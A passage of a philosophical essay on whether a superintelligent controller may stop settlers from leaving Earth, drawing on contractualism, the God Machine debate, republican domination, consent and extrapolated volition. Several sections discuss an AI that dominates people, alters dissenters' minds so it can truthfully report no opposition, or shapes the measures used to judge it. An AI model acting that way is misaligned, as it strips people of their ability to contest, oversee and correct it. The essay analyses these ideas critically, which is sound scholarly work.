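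This is the ex ante version of contractualism, which judges a principle by the prospects it gives each person in advance. Johann Frick defends it in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). In one of his cases, a million children will die of a disease unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it fails and the child dies. Anyone who cared only about a particular child might well choose the second vaccine for her. Frick thinks we can therefore justify it to every child, even though about a thousand of them will die.

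Critics who prefer an ex post version judge a principle by how people actually end up. About a thousand children will die so that the others can keep the use of a leg. Each of those thousand has a much stronger complaint than anyone would have had under the first vaccine, and telling their parents that it was a good bet seems a bit glib.

The ex post version's verdict on the settlers depends on how it treats improbable complaints. If a catastrophe happens, each victim loses a whole life, which is worse than losing a tenth of one. If we ignore how unlikely this is, the controller must stop the settlers, but it must also stop people from driving to the beach. If we discount the complaint by the chance that anybody will ever have it, it shrinks to a ten-millionth of a life and the settlers may go.

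Discounting in this way gives contractualism the strange consequence of forbidding a departure that would kill about 1,000 people while allowing one that might end civilisation, although the expected number of deaths among the living is the same. Suppose that instead of a small chance of killing everyone, the settlement would release a poison that gives each person outside a separate 1 in 10 million chance of death. The expected number of deaths would still be about 1,000, but somebody would be practically certain to die. The complaint would then no longer need discounting, so the controller could stop the settlers.

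Ex ante contractualism is hard to accept when the risk is large. If there were a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, each person outside would have an expected loss of a twentieth of a life, which is still less than the tenth of a life each settler stands to lose. The controller would have to let the settlers go, even though the expected death toll would be 500 million. I think this is a decisive objection to never adding up complaints. Some philosophers allow us to add complaints that are close enough in strength, and a twentieth of a life is surely close enough to a tenth. The expected loss in the original case, a ten-millionth of a life, is not, so they can condemn this departure and still allow the original one.

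The result also depends on how far in advance we compare people's prospects. Suppose the controller chooses its policy before anybody knows who will want to leave. Each person has roughly a 1 in a million chance of turning out to be a settler, so her expected loss from a ban is 1/1,000,000 × 1/10, or one ten-millionth of a life. Her expected loss from allowing the departure is the same, so the complaints against the two policies are equally strong and the settlers no longer have an enormous advantage.

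One way to resist this is Frick's requirement that we be able to justify each stage of a plan to every person, given what we know when that stage begins. Otherwise we could hold a lottery to choose the victim of a deadly medical experiment, on the grounds that the plan improved everyone's prospects before the draw. By Frick's standard, the controller would have to justify the ban again when the settlers came forward and it knew whom it was detaining, and their complaint would then be a million times stronger.

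### The complaints of future people

The 10¹⁶ future lives that pushed the settlers' case over the threshold have much less effect here, because weak complaints don't add up to a strong one, however many there are. Many of these people may have no complaint at all, because the catastrophe would prevent them from existing. The non-identity problem weakens the complaints of those who exist only because the settlers left.

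Emma Curran makes a more general version of this argument in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022). Longtermists think we have very strong reasons to improve the far future because so many people could live in it. Curran argues that efforts to reduce catastrophic risk answer only extremely weak claims from future people, whether we look at those people's prospects in advance or at how things turn out. The benefits of these efforts are large only when added up across people, so anyone who is sceptical about adding up weak claims should also be sceptical about these efforts.

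Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that the stakes in the far future are high enough to determine what we ought to do in many of our most important decisions. An early version of the argument relied on what Andreas Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future* (2019), calls the Stakes Principle. Under this principle, when the stakes are very high, constraints and personal prerogatives tend to be insignificant, so we ought simply to do what is best. Mogensen rejects the principle. One objection to it is that sparing 10¹⁶ people a mild headache would do an immense amount of good, but it doesn't seem permissible to torture someone to achieve this.

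In a later version, Greaves and MacAskill limit the argument to decisions where no serious side constraint applies. Decisions about where to donate money usually meet that condition, but a decision to detain 10,000 peaceful people doesn't. Someone who accepts everything they say about the value of the far future can consistently think the settlers have a right to go.

Contractualism protects the settlers without first resolving population ethics, but many people will feel that it leaves something out. If everyone died tonight, we would lose all future human history, and this seems terrible even if no merely possible person has a complaint about it. Scanlon can partly agree, because he offers contractualism as an account of what we owe to each other and allows that other things matter too. But if the survival of civilisation is one of those things, it might sometimes matter enough to justify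 wronging the settlers. A contractualist who admits this needs to say when, and Alexander could then ask why she draws the line there.

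## The God Machine and the freedom to do wrong

If the controller makes the settlers stay, it takes away some of their freedom, whatever rights they have. According to Premise 4, this loss is tolerable. The closest detailed debate is about a machine that stops murderers, which is much easier to justify than making settlers stay.

Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, imagine that by 2050 engineers can build signalling devices into the neurons of human embryos. A global network carries the signals to a self-improving computer, the God Machine, which monitors everybody's thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions and can change them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. When a man intends to kill and is certain to go through with it, the machine intervenes and he "changes his mind". It acts only when the harm to a sentient being would pass a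 set threshold, so it ignores minor lies and infidelities. It rarely has to act, because biomedical and other methods have already made people far more altruistic and just.

In a later exchange, *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) lists murder, torture and rape as acts the machine prevents, and explains why it leaves petty theft alone. Persson and Savulescu think that interfering with someone's freedom is bad in itself, so an intervention is justified only if it prevents something worse, such as a murder but not the theft of a bicycle. Their defence of the machine therefore depends on how much the lost freedom is worth.

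### A mechanism that never has to act

Savulescu and Persson borrow an argument from Harry Frankfurt, who in 1969 attacked the principle of alternate possibilities. According to this principle, you are responsible for an act only if you could have done otherwise. Suppose you find a wallet, think about it, and decide to return it. Unknown to you, a mechanism in your brain would have made you decide to return it if you had been about to keep it. The mechanism never acts, but because of it you couldn't have decided otherwise. You still seem to deserve as much credit as someone without the mechanism, because you acted for the same reasons.

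The God Machine would give everyone a mechanism like this to prevent grave wrongs. A woman who never comes close to deciding to kill anyone would still be responsible for her decency.

The philosopher John Harris, their most persistent critic, compares this to staying in a room without knowing that the door is locked. You are not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu agree, but they say you still stay freely. They ask us to imagine that you don't know whether the door is locked and could check, but don't bother because you want to stay anyway. They think it would be peculiar if whether you stayed freely depended on a lock that you freely chose not to try.

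The locked room comes from John Locke. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) quotes a summary of Locke's verdict that the man stays voluntarily but isn't at liberty to go. This seems right, and it shows that the two sides are partly addressing different questions. The man stays freely because of how he came to stay, but he isn't free to leave because he would fail if he tried. Frankfurt's case is good evidence that responsibility depends on how you came to act, but it doesn't show that being able to leave is worthless.

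Harris also argues that anyone who rejects the principle Frankfurt attacks must reject the principle that "ought" implies "can". Persson and Savulescu take him to argue that "ought" implies "can" only if determinism is false, and that if determinism is false, people can act otherwise. They reply that you can have a duty to stay in the room as long as you can stay, whether or not you can leave. They also point out that Harris elsewhere says freedom is probably compatible with determinism, which undermines his first step. Someone who holds that view can say that "you could have left" just means that you would have left if you had decided to. Oddly, this reading may imply that a man is able to kill even when the God Machine stops him from deciding to. It may still be true that he would have killed if he had decided to.

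For dissenters, the main problem is that Frankfurt's argument covers only people on whom the mechanism never acts. If the controller set the machine to prevent departures, it would leave ten billion people alone and act only on the 10,000 settlers who wanted to go. They would decide to stay because the machine made them, and Frankfurt's case gives no reason to think they would be staying freely.

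### What an unused option is worth

Harris gives several examples of people who lose an option without finding out. Officials secretly cancel your passport, but you never try to travel. The God Machine swaps a dying patient's hoarded painkillers for sugar pills, and she dies without trying to take them. It erases Harris's Italian while he sleeps, and he never again has occasion to speak it. Harris thinks each of them has clearly lost something.

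He accuses Persson and Savulescu of denying this, which isn't quite fair. In *Enharrisment* (2016), they say that the God Machine does undermine freedom but might be justified anyway, because freedom must be balanced against other values such as well-being. The examples do count against the view that the machine reduces freedom only when it acts.

They also suggest that the size of the loss depends on the option. Hardly anyone has reason to value being able to torture a child, but a great many people value a passport they may never use. A ban on leaving the controller's territory takes away everyone's option to leave. In the settlers' case, suppose the ban harms each of the ten billion people who stay behind as much as losing a ten-millionth of a life, or about four minutes. Their combined loss is equivalent to 1,000 lives. Stopping the settlers then does twice as much harm as the simple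 sum included, which breaks the tie in favour of letting them go. Some people would give up far more than four minutes to keep a way out, though others wouldn't miss it.

### The freedom to fall

In *Paradise Lost*, Milton's God says that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris (2010) bases his best-known objection on this line in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, arguing that the ability to do right has no moral worth without the freedom to do wrong. He would rather improve people's behaviour through upbringing, education and better thinking in general.

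Persson and Savulescu answer by pointing to the victims. They quote Ivan in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who describes a couple's systematic abuse of their little daughter and asks why anyone should know good and evil "when it costs so much". Any good in the abusers' freedom is tiny compared with what the child suffers. It is hard to disagree, because if the freedom to commit such acts outweighed the suffering, a passer-by would have a reason to hesitate before pulling an attacker off his victim. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes David DeGrazia's similar view that moral behaviour is extremely important however free it is. It also quotes a doubter, Bronstein, who asks whether moral perfection is worth a large-scale loss of human autonomy.

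Theologians have long used a version of Harris's idea to explain why a good God permits evil. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* describes this free-will defence, but argues that many ways of improving people's motives wouldn't restrict their freedom to be immoral. A treatment that removes a prejudice, for example, may just help someone act on judgements she already holds. This is a good defence of such treatments, but it doesn't apply to the God Machine.

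Michael Hauskeller, another critic of moral enhancement, discusses the problem through Alex, the violent teenager in Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*. Doctors condition Alex until the thought of violence makes him ill. Hauskeller admits that it is hard to see how a world without evil could be worse than one in which people are free to do evil and actually do it, but he still defends the freedom. The novel also shows that such a treatment can take away more than anyone intended, because Alex can no longer bear Beethoven, whose music the doctors played during the films they used to condition him.

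"Freedom to fall" can mean the freedom to do wrong or the freedom to choose to do wrong. A police officer who grabs an attacker's arm takes away only the first, while the God Machine takes away both. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, thinks an Aristotelian reading of the objection may avoid the reply based on the God Machine. But Harris would still have to explain why the freedom to fall matters more than people behaving well.

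Harris also objects that the machine would prevent people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from petty theft and tax evasion, and that nothing anyone could realistically learn from an atrocity is worth the atrocity. They are surely right about that, but their design also prevents people from learning in cases where nobody would be harmed. A man whom the police stop on his way to kill his brother finds out what he was capable of, whereas under the God Machine he would lose interest or forget he ever had the idea.

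Because nobody notices the machine at work, people couldn't be sure which of their good decisions were their own. *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* argues that nobody could then justifiably praise themselves or others for refraining from grossly immoral acts. Losing that praise may not matter much in the case of murder, since few of us expect praise for not killing anyone. But the uncertainty would matter a lot to a settler who decided to stay and wanted to know whether she had really changed her mind.

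### Slavery and the assembly

Harris thinks that living under the God Machine is like selling yourself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu compare it to a social contract, in which people accept laws that restrict them a little. A master can interfere with anything a slave does, whereas the machine blocks only a few terrible acts. But Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, points out that the same techniques could control people's motives in general, so people would live under a sort of master even while it left them alone.

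Harris also asks how anybody could regulate, challenge or review the machine. In reply, Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review it regularly. The assembly would decide which borderline acts to prevent, and the case for preventing a permitted act would get stronger if people began to commit it often. But some acts, such as killing and torturing innocent people without their consent, would stay on the forbidden list for ever, and others would stay on the permitted list for ever. If members of the assembly were about to decide to move one of these acts, the machine would interfere. Persson and Savulescu admit that this limits democracy, but they say democracy is fallible, since Germany democratically elected Hitler. (His party won the most seats without a majority, and President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor.)

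The permanent list of permitted acts could be a dissenter's best protection. If it included leaving and criticising the machine, no majority could ban either. But Persson and Savulescu don't say what would be on the list or who would write it. Germany's constitution also puts human dignity beyond amendment, but a member of parliament can still propose an amendment and argue for it, and the judges who strike it down have to give reasons. The God Machine would remove the member's desire to propose the amendment.

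The lists would also need interpreting. People disagree about whether a doctor kills a patient by switching off a ventilator, and listing "killing innocent people" doesn't settle it. If the machine decides, the assembly loses control of the cases it was supposed to review. Harris imagines a machine that concludes that the pleasures of the eye and the flesh lead people astray, and so makes all future children blind and incapable of sexual pleasure. The example is extreme, but the machine in the original story does teach and develop itself.

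### Reading everybody's mind

The machine has to monitor everyone to find the few people it needs to stop. Persson and Savulescu accept that this might look like a gross violation of privacy. They reply that an all-knowing God would also read everyone's mind, but nobody complains that God violates their privacy. If people had a right to privacy that God violated, God wouldn't be perfectly good, so they suggest that perhaps there is no such right.

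This argument is too hasty. Believers may be comfortable with God knowing their thoughts because they think God is perfectly good, and they have no similar assurance about a computer. A right to privacy could also be a right against other people and the things they build, as a right to vote is a right against the state. Someone who doesn't believe in God has no reason to accept the comparison.

A better defence would say what people get in return. Suppose that without the machine, one person in 200 would be murdered, each losing 40 years of life. Preventing every murder would then add an average of 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, to each person's life. Some people might accept a lifetime of mind-reading for ten extra weeks and a world without torture or rape. Others would refuse, especially if they knew they would start avoiding certain thoughts. People try out ideas they would never act on,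 and doubts about a controller usually begin that way. The machine is supposed to ignore such doubts, but anyone who has them would have to trust that it does.

The same defence is much weaker for the settlers. Stopping them from leaving gives each person outside about four minutes. The controller also doesn't need to read anyone's mind to stop them, because 10,000 people can't secretly board a starship.

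### Punishing, blocking and altering

Persson and Savulescu observe that laws take away the freedom to commit serious crimes but leave people able to commit them. Some people deliberately break a law and go to prison to show that the law is unjust. Punishment leaves the decision to the person threatened with it, which is why it fails against Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. It wouldn't work well on leavers either, since the controller can't punish them once they are out of reach.

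Blocking physically prevents a person from acting without changing his mind. Yudkowsky's Sysop worked this way. In an interview in *To Be Human is to Be Better* (Savulescu and Giannopoulou, 2025), Savulescu describes an ankle bracelet that detects when an adult is about to abuse a child and immobilises him until the police can come. The man still wants what he wanted before, but he knows that something has stopped him, so he can object if the bracelet has made a mistake.

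The God Machine alters the decision itself. Sparrow contrasts this with moral education, in which a teacher must be ready to justify what she teaches and might be wrong. Someone who adjusts a brain only needs the adjustment to work. Sparrow thinks this difference affects a person's freedom even if both methods leave the brain in the same state.

Changing a person's decision may also require changing much else about them. *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* questions whether the machine makes sense, given how beliefs and desires normally lead to intentions. If a man still hates his brother, wants to kill him and thinks he could get away with it, it is unclear what it would mean for him to decide against it for no reason. To give him a reason, the machine would have to change his beliefs or desires. To make a settler who has planned to leave since childhood decide to stay, it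 might have to change most of what she cares about.

A controller that only adds up well-being might still prefer this method. If it locks the hangar, the settlers lose the equivalent of 1,000 lives, but if it makes them stop wanting to go, they may feel no loss, so by the same sum stopping them does almost no harm. Harris's lost Italian suggests why this is wrong. The settlers have lost both the lives they had planned and the ability to mind, yet this counts as an improvement in a sum that measures only frustration.

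Most dissenters could probably accept punishment for serious crimes, and many could accept blocking if it were limited to acts like murder and they could find out about it and object. They have much less reason to accept altering, because it can remove the objection along with the act. A controller that altered every objector could truthfully report that nobody opposed it. The exception is someone who asks for the change, as a man frightened of his own temper might. Sparrow agrees that people can sometimes increase their autonomy by modifying their own motives, but a dissenter hasn't authorised the machine to modify his.

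### From murder to dissent

The case for preventing murder is that a definite victim is about to die and the freedom to commit murder is worth very little. Neither reason applies to the settlers, who aren't about to kill anyone and want to leave for good reasons. The machine in the original story wouldn't stop them, because it intervenes only when someone intends a grave harm and is certain to go through with it.

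Research is harder to classify. A physicist whose experiment would destroy the planet is curious and intends no harm, so a machine that checked only for murderous intentions wouldn't stop her. Persson and Savulescu say we could imagine the machine preventing unintentional atrocities as well. It would then have to predict the results of experiments, and reading the physicist's mind wouldn't help if she were mistaken. A controller that could make such predictions could simply warn her, and most physicists would stop.

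Savulescu says that people shouldn't be immobilised for going to a protest about immigration, and that constant surveillance for minor offences would be very burdensome. He also says that real God Machines would make mistakes, as courts do, and that the thought experiment is only meant to test whether freedom must always come first. Someone who accepts his answer about child abuse can therefore consistently reject controls on protest.

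The plan for the assembly is harder to limit to legislators. A legislator who votes to take killing off the forbidden list hasn't killed anybody, but the machine would change her mind because of what others might do after the vote. Somebody who campaigns to switch the machine off poses the same danger, since her success would allow the murders it now prevents. If that danger justifies altering the legislator's decision, it seems to justify altering the campaigner's too. Persson and Savulescu could avoid this by putting such campaigns on the permanent list of permitted acts, but then the public could vote to abolish the machine, and the ban on killing would no longer be irrevocable.

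## Domination, consent and the controller's authority

Even if the controller is right about the danger and acting would violate nobody's rights, it might still lack the authority to decide. A passer-by needs no special authority to pull an attacker off his victim, and neither does a controller that stops a murderer. The settlers' case is different because reasonable people could disagree about whether to accept a 1 in 10 million chance of catastrophe. According to premise 5, the controller may settle this question for everyone.

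Stopping the settlers from leaving doesn't require them to have a duty to obey. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, separate authority, which gives people reasons to do as they are told, from coercive power, which restricts what they can do. A self-driving car that won't exceed a certain speed restricts its passengers without commanding them to do anything. A controller that locks the hangar doesn't command anything either, so its defender only has to show that it is permitted to lock it. That still needs an argument, since a kidnapper can also lock people in without being entitled to.

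### A kind master

Some political philosophers think nobody should hold this much power, however well they use it. They call themselves republicans, after a tradition that goes back to ancient Rome. Philip Pettit, the best-known of them today, says that one person dominates another to the extent that she can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the person interfering to track the interests of those affected, as they themselves judge them. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes an earlier wording, in which the dominating person can interfere "with impunity and at will".

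Domination and interference can each occur without the other. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes for years, but he is still dominated because he can do so only while his master lets him. Taxation interferes with a citizen, but on Pettit's view her government doesn't dominate her if she can challenge the tax laws and help to change them.

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) applies this to superintelligence. He starts from a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that, if we're lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow thinks being a pet would be no more attractive if the AI were friendly, since even a dog with the run of the house has that freedom only as long as its owner allows it.

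Sparrow rejects the reply that a friendly AI's power wouldn't be arbitrary because it would interfere only in our interests. A dictator who interferes only for our good, he answers, is still a dictator. He thinks power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". Rulers must justify what they do in terms that citizens accept, and if they fail, citizens must be able to check them, in the last resort by overthrowing them. A friendly AI could meet the first condition by asking people what they want and then doing it, but it couldn't meet the second if, as most writers on superintelligence assume, it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power.

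Republicans usually respond to domination by reforming institutions, whether by tightening mandates, strengthening oversight or replacing officials. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that such reforms don't help when the domination comes from the gap in ability itself. Legislators can change a central bank's mandate because they understand its work well enough to judge it. A legal right to override a superintelligence is of little use if nobody can exercise it in practice.

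The Sysop would leave objectors alone, but they could still complain of domination because it could silence them at any time. Sparrow expects people in that position to pander to the AI, as cats and dogs work to please whoever feeds them. Pettit's rough test for domination is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. The test depends on people knowing who has power over them, and they might not know this under a controller as unobtrusive as the one Bostrom imagines.

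Sparrow concludes that we should reconsider whether to build superintelligence at all, but that advice comes too late for anyone who already lives after the singularity. If domination consists in the capacity to interfere, a superintelligence dominates people just as much when it doesn't govern them, so it couldn't free them by stepping down. Sparrow also admits that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become AI's pets. His argument therefore identifies a drawback of control that good behaviour can't remove, but it doesn't show that this drawback always outweighs the benefits. It does strengthen the settlers' complaint, because moving out of the controller's reach is one of very few ways to escape its domination, and a controller that stops them from leaving keeps them under its power permanently.

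### A controller that cannot want otherwise

Some AI theorists hope to guarantee people's safety by building a friendly AI that never wants to harm them. Sparrow concedes that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he answers that we would still be at the AI's mercy because it could harm us if it wanted to. He thinks we would be free only if its design made it impossible for it ever to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he isn't sure that the result would count as an agent. Fixed motives would also be dangerous if the machine's idea of our interests came to differ from our own.

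Being able to interfere with someone if one wanted to can't be enough for domination, since almost everyone has that ability. Your neighbour could burn your house down tonight, but she would probably go to prison, so you are protected by her inability to do it with impunity. If the point of such protection is to make your safety robust, a motive that nothing could change might protect you better than a police force. Gravity can kill people, but it doesn't dominate them. A controller with truly unalterable motives would be rather like Worley's version of the Sysop, in which the protections run as unconscious rules.

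But a guarantee of this kind protects people only against what it rules out. A controller that can't want anyone to come to harm may stop the settlers to keep ten billion people from running the risk. The settlers will say that it is ignoring their interests as they judge them, which is what Pettit means by arbitrary interference. To meet Pettit's standard, the controller would need a fixed motive to give way whenever people successfully contest its decisions, and someone other than the controller would have to judge whether they had succeeded.

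Somebody also has to choose the motives. If a few programmers fix them permanently, everyone born later lives under those programmers' decision, and after the programmers die, nobody can reverse it.

### Dissenters without a controller

Removing the controller wouldn't necessarily free dissenters. Republican theorists have traditionally wanted a state partly because the strong dominate the weak without one. If a thousand groups each had a superintelligence, a person who had none would face a thousand potential masters. She might play them off against each other or ask one for protection, but her protector could then do more or less what it liked with her.

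The same could happen inside the settlement. Ten thousand people on a starship depend on whoever controls the air supply. A settler who quarrelled with the captain would have nobody to appeal to and might be worse off than an objector on Earth.

The settlers might also come to dominate the people they left. If they acquired weapons that could strike Earth and nobody could retaliate, they could interfere in the lives of ten billion people. This would be domination even if the settlers were peaceful, because Sparrow's argument against kind masters applies to them too. A republican therefore can't simply side with the settlers. She would want each side to be able to check the other, perhaps through agreed inspections or, more crudely, through the threat of retaliation.

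### Consent

On an older view, governments get their authority from the consent of the people they govern. If ten billion people understood what they were doing and asked a superintelligence to protect them, they would have little ground to object when it did. The social contract that Torres proposes for after the singularity would presumably work this way, but dissenters haven't agreed to it.

Other people's consent can't substitute for the settlers' own. John Locke argued that nobody can transfer to a government more power than he has himself. If none of the ten billion has a right to lock the settlers in, they can't give the controller that right, however many of them consent. They can give it their right of self-defence, but the controller then has to show that the settlers are liable to defensive force, which is doubtful while they are only preparing to leave.

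Even the ten billion may not have validly consented. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), which considers whether AI could replace voting, objects that people can't commit to something they don't understand. This seems too strict, since patients validly consent to operations they couldn't follow in detail. But a patient knows roughly what the surgeon will do, can ask for a second opinion, and will probably leave the surgeon's care within a week. Someone who accepts a permanent ruler far cleverer than herself has none of these protections, and she can't consent on behalf of her grandchildren.

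Locke thought that anyone who enjoys the benefits of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws while he is there, even if he is only travelling on the roads. David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that we might as well say a man on a ship consents to the captain's rule by staying aboard, although he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left. Hume was thinking of poor peasants, who could not easily leave their country because they knew no foreign language and lived from day to day on their wages.

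Under the Sysop, nowhere would be outside the controller's authority. Staying in a place shows consent only if a person can leave it. A controller that stops settlers from leaving therefore can't claim tacit consent from them, or from the other ten billion people who stay without objecting. If it let people go, staying might become evidence of consent, at least for those who could afford a starship.

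### What an ideal self would want

A defender of control might say that the settlers would agree to stay if they understood the danger. We do sometimes rely on hypothetical consent, as when a surgeon operates on an unconscious stranger who would almost certainly say yes. But the surgeon has to guess because the stranger can't answer, while the settlers can answer and have said no. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin also objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday you discover that it is valuable. The fact that you would have agreed on Monday doesn't entitle anyone to make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

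Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a much more elaborate kind of hypothetical consent. A superintelligence's first task would be to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed together. It would then act where those wishes agreed. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's "volition" is therefore box B, even though he decided on box A, and giving him box A wouldn't really help him.

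Fred would readily accept box B once somebody explained, so Yudkowsky calls this a short-distance extrapolation. At a medium distance, Fred would agree only after a long education and a lot of argument. At a long distance, he would not understand his own extrapolated wish.

The settlers might need to learn very little or a great deal before they wanted to stay. If the controller has found a fault in their reactor, it only has to tell them. If they would lose interest in the voyage only after fifty years of study, it is much less clear that this wiser opinion is theirs. A woman of seventy may think she wasted her twenties playing in a band, but this wouldn't have entitled anyone to take away her guitar at the time.

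Yudkowsky agrees as far as humans are concerned. A helpful friend shouldn't extrapolate beyond what Fred would readily accept, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". His reasons are that we predict each other badly and have an evolved tendency to meddle in other people's lives for their own good. He thinks a superintelligence needs different precautions. He sees little moral difference between a genie shooting Fred and a genie warning Fred that his wish is dangerous, then granting it because Fred insists. But this is a reason to protect Fred from his own wish, whereas the controller wants to stop the settlers mainly to protect other people.

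### How extrapolated volition treats disagreement

Yudkowsky didn't want the AI to force people's wishes to agree. If they turned out to want nothing in common, it should report failure. Where they partly agreed, it wouldn't just count heads, and a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might counter a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. Preventing something would also take less agreement than steering humanity towards something specific. (Before he had finished the document he began to doubt that programmers should fix these rules in advance, because they might make the system too hard to change.)

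The rules don't help the settlers much. There are a million other people for each settler, so even if each settler's wish counted a thousand times as much as anyone else's, the others would still outweigh them by a thousand to one. The bias towards preventing things doesn't resolve the matter either, because the ten billion may want to prevent the departure and the settlers want to prevent the ban.

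A correspondent named Christian Rovner told Yudkowsky he was uncomfortable with a design that could coerce individuals. Yudkowsky admitted that it could. He called it "a real possibility" that if 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity wanted one thing and 20 per cent another, the 80 per cent would disenfranchise the rest. He had considered letting the AI follow each person's volition separately, but he objected that individuals could never rewrite the rules that keep them apart, so any mistake in those rules would last for ever. A collective system, he argued, could later hand power to individuals. He conceded that if libertarianism is correct, his design is wrong despite this argument.

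His main safeguard was a possible Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The judge might save a minority from something monstrous, but would be less likely to save 10,000 settlers, because that would mean rejecting an otherwise wonderful future for their sake.

Yudkowsky didn't claim that humanity's extrapolated volition could bind someone who disagrees with it. He wrote that it would have "no moral authority" and that he would be under no obligation to change his mind to match it. He also allowed that his own extrapolated volition might differ from humanity's. If a settler's wiser self would still want to leave, the controller doesn't have even her hypothetical consent, and is overriding her because of what other people's idealised selves want. If her wiser self would want to stay, the controller ought to tell her so, and she would be foolish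 to ignore it. But she can still refuse this advice, and if she does, she hasn't consented.

### Majority decision

The controller could ask people as they are and count the votes. Voting has a claim to authority when people have to act together and can't agree, because everyone gets an equal say. The losers don't have to believe that the winners were right, and they may win next time, but the settlers can't expect to. The settlers can also object to who gets to vote, since they would win unanimously if they voted alone. The ten billion can reply that the risk falls on them. This is a good reason to give them a say, but people who vote on traffic laws usually impose speed limits and driving tests on each other and rarely forbid a minority to travel at all.

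Majorities today also have practical reasons for restraint. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a forum post, points out that nobody in ordinary politics can suddenly oppress 49 per cent of the population without risk or harm to themselves. A narrow majority that barely cares about an issue won't vote for a policy that would start a civil war. If an AI were certain to win on its behalf, the same majority might vote for the policy.

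Steingrüber and Baum ask when a democratic procedure could justify coercion through an AI. They mostly have everyday systems in mind, such as an assistant that refuses to buy you meat because its makers built in that value. Anyone who thinks that only democratic control can prevent illegitimate coercion has to defend four claims: that the AI's rules can really coerce people, that this coercion would be unjustified without a vote, that a democratic procedure can justify it, and that leaving the rules to moral experts cannot solve the problem.

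Whether the assistant coerces you depends on your alternatives. If you can easily buy the meat yourself or switch to another assistant, it coerces you no more than a vegan supermarket does. Steingrüber and Baum therefore suggest keeping many AIs with different values available. That remedy mostly fails against a controller of the whole world, because people who want to get away from it can't switch to an alternative. So the first claim is easy to establish in the settlers' case.

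The third claim is the most troublesome. Steingrüber and Baum explain that the case for democracy starts from moral uncertainty. Nobody can prove which values are correct, so a fair procedure is supposed to decide instead. But the procedure itself rests on values, such as the equality of votes, which somebody could also reasonably reject. People who disagree deeply may also agree on very little. The settlers and the ten billion could probably all endorse a ban on murder, but they don't all endorse a ban on leaving. If the controller bans leaving anyway, it again imposes values on people who reject them.

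Experts might justify their decisions by weighing each moral theory by the chance that it is true. But a theory the controller thinks is almost certainly false can then determine the outcome, so this method is unlikely to reassure dissenters. A vote would at least give dissenters a chance to change some minds first.

### Superior knowledge

The philosopher David Estlund calls the step from knowing best to having the right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy". Your doctor may know that you ought to stop smoking, but that doesn't entitle her to break into your house and take your cigarettes. The same objection applies to the argument that people should leave government to a superintelligence because it knows best, as airline passengers leave the landing to the pilot.

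The philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority gives knowledge a larger role. On his service conception, an authority is legitimate when following it helps you do what you already had reason to do. The settlers have a very strong reason not to cause the deaths of ten billion people. If the controller is much better than they are at judging such dangers, they would act on that reason more reliably by following it. They wouldn't need to understand its reasoning as long as they could check its record, as legislators can check whether a central bank has kept inflation down.

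Rost considers this the most promising way to make a governing AI legitimate, but expects it to get harder as the gap in ability between the AI and humans grows. A superintelligence would change the world so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it. It could also anticipate and shape the measures people used to judge it. A good record is very weak evidence about extremely rare disasters. It would take about 30 million departures without a catastrophe to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the chance of one per departure was below 1 in 10 million. A controller that forbids departures never collects this evidence, so its record would look just as good if its estimate of the risk were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

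Raz later limited his account of authority to matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for yourself, such as whether a reactor will explode. Whether to spend your life in another star system is mostly not such a matter, except for the danger to everyone else.

### Reasons that nobody can follow

John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only when those who use it can justify it to all reasonable citizens. Rost distinguishes two ways a superintelligence might fail this test. Its reasoning might be opaque because we lack the tools to inspect it, which engineers may be able to fix. Or it might be incomprehensible, so that no human could follow it even with complete access. A diligent reader can follow even a difficult 200-page court judgment because she and the judge have the same kind of mind. Rost expects a superintelligent ruler to be incomprehensible,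 since it would lose its advantage if it reasoned only in ways that humans could follow.

Opacity is already hard to deal with in ordinary software. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a commercial program that predicts reoffending, but only with warnings about its limitations. The program was a simple statistical model that people could have understood if its developer hadn't kept it secret. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that opacity makes a system less legitimate however accurate it is, because people who can't tell why it acted will see even its correct decisions as arbitrary. But Abiri allows for "credible substitutes" when people can't have the reasons.

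A substitute may be easier to find than Rost suggests, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A supercomputer might take years to find the prime factors of a very large number, but a phone can multiply them in an instant. A superintelligence might likewise discover the danger by methods no human could follow, and then show the settlers a particular machine that someone in their colony could build.

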